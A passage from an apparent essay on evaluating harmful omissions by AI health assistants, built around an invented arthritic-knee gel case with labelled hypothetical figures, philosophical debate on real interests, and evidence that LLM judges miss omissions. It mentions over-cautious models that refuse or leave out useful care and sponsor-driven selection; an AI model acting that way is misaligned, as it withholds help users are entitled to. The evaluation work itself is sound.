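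These figures measure exposure, and the same omission can affect readers differently. A specialist who reads an answer without the obvious blood test will probably order it anyway, whereas a patient may never learn that it exists. The professional test also lets experts decide what counts as relevant, and a patient may care about something the experts don't, such as the price. Sarela (2024), in *The Supreme Court's decision in McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board*, asks whether the ruling condones injustice in healthcare. Evaluators could instead ask well-informed patients what would have changed their minds, but the patients will disagree, and the evaluator has to decide how many must name an omission before it counts as a fault.

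### Impartiality

An evaluator can sometimes identify a fault without judging what is good for the user. If the selection changes when only a third party's interest changes, as in a paired sponsorship test, the user's needs can't explain the difference, even if the favoured care home is a good one. This makes impartiality the easiest of the four standards to test and the hardest for a company to dispute.

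However, an assistant can pass this test and still give terrible advice, for example by never mentioning home care, whoever the sponsor is. There are also some interests that an outsider cannot switch off. A brand's years of advertising may have shaped the text a model learned from, and every developer has an interest in avoiding blame. Gringras compares over-cautious models to doctors who order unnecessary tests for fear of being sued. He cites a survey of 824 doctors in high-risk specialties in Pennsylvania, in which 93 per cent reported practising this kind of defensive medicine.

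### One missing treatment

The standards can disagree about a single omission. Suppose people ask an assistant what to do about an arthritic knee. It describes exercise classes, injections and surgery, but 19 times out of 20 it leaves out an anti-inflammatory gel that costs £5. In a randomised trial, 40 per cent of people without the assistant consider the gel, compared with 25 per cent of people with it. Further invented studies find the following:

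| Standard | Finding | Is the omission a fault? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Endorsement | 80% of patients accept it when told that the assistant keeps answers to three treatments | No |
| Informed deliberation | 60% of a patient panel consider the gel after a balanced briefing | Yes |
| Relevance, judged by doctors | A responsible body of doctors thinks the gel isn't worth mentioning | No |
| Relevance, judged by patients | 15% of well-informed patients would have tried it first | Yes |
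| Impartiality | The assistant omits the gel just as often when a clinic that sells injections is the sponsor | No |

Most patients can be content with a short answer even if a longer one would have spared a minority an injection. Average acceptance shouldn't outweigh a serious loss to a few, so for decisions about health or money the patients' version of relevance seems the better guide. Deliberation suits public issues, where no single expert can say what matters, and endorsement suits matters of taste. If the assistant left out the gel only when the clinic was the sponsor, that would be a fault even if the gel were useless, because the patient's knee would be the same in both cases.

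The time it takes to read about the gel matters too. If a sentence about it takes ten seconds to read, 1,000 patients spend less than three hours on it in total, and 150 of them try a cheap treatment first. But advocates of a hundred other remedies could make the same kind of argument for inclusion, and including them all would add 17 minutes to the answer. It is fairer to compare the gel with the least useful item already in the answer, which for someone with mild pain may be surgery.

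### Who can say what a person's interests are

These disagreements stem from a problem that Lukes faced in his account of power. If power can shape what people want, their stated wishes aren't a reliable guide to their interests, but an observer who overrules those wishes may be imposing his own. Lukes answered that identifying someone's real interests is "not up to A, but to B", where A has the power and B is subject to it. B has to choose with relative autonomy and, in particular, independently of A.

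Ted Benton objected in 1981 that this still leaves an observer to decide which conditions count as autonomous, when A's influence has faded enough, and whether some third party has taken A's place. Lukes later conceded that no set of real interests would be "the last word on the matter". What counts as a real interest depends on the purpose of the inquiry, and the researcher has to justify that choice. Lukes still thought that evidence could help, and cited women's groups in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, described by the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, whose members quickly stopped seeing traditions of deference as good. He found this compelling, provided that nobody else was putting pressure on the women.

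This rules out some judges of an assistant's influence. The company that runs the assistant is in A's position, so it can't settle the matter by declaring that its users are better off. The same assistant can't settle it either by explaining the omission and then asking whether the user minds. An evaluator could have patients talk to an independent doctor before they judge the omission of the gel. Benton's worry would then apply to the doctor. Using several advisers with different views would reduce that worry but not remove it.

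### What an evaluation must state

An evaluation that calls an influence harmful should state:

- the size of the effect on what people consider, the baseline and the population
- the standard it applies, why that standard suits the decision, and what result would have counted as acceptable, all fixed before the data came in
- who made the judgement, what they knew, who paid them and how far they disagreed
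- the evidence that the missing item is valid, and what the answer would have to drop or lengthen to include it
- how the evaluators found the omission, and how many omissions their method misses.

The last item needs particular care if a model does the judging. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) compared how well a judge detects altered facts and omissions in clinical texts, using a score where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect discrimination. The judge scored 0.811 for altered facts and 0.575 for omissions. Telling it to check for completeness as well didn't appear to help, because this raised the false alarm rate from 52.8 to 72.9 per cent on a set of texts with no omissions.

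Agreement with human experts doesn't guarantee that a judge can detect omissions either. In IatroBench, the main judge found no omission harm in 86.6 per cent of the responses that a more detailed evaluation had flagged for omission harm. Yet two physicians using the judge's scoring rules agreed with it about as well as they agreed with each other, or better. Gringras attributes the failure to the rules, which limit how harshly anyone can score a refusal that refers the patient to usable help.

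For the knee gel, a complete finding might read: "Compared with no assistant, this assistant lowered the share of people with arthritic knees who considered the gel from 40 to 25 per cent on the day of the conversation. After independent medical advice, 30 of 200 patients (15 per cent) would have tried the gel first, which exceeds the 5 per cent limit set in advance. Two physicians checked every answer to see whether it left out the gel. A responsible body of doctors would not have mentioned the gel." Someone who thinks doctors should decide what is relevant can reject the judgement that the omission is a fault and still use the measurement.
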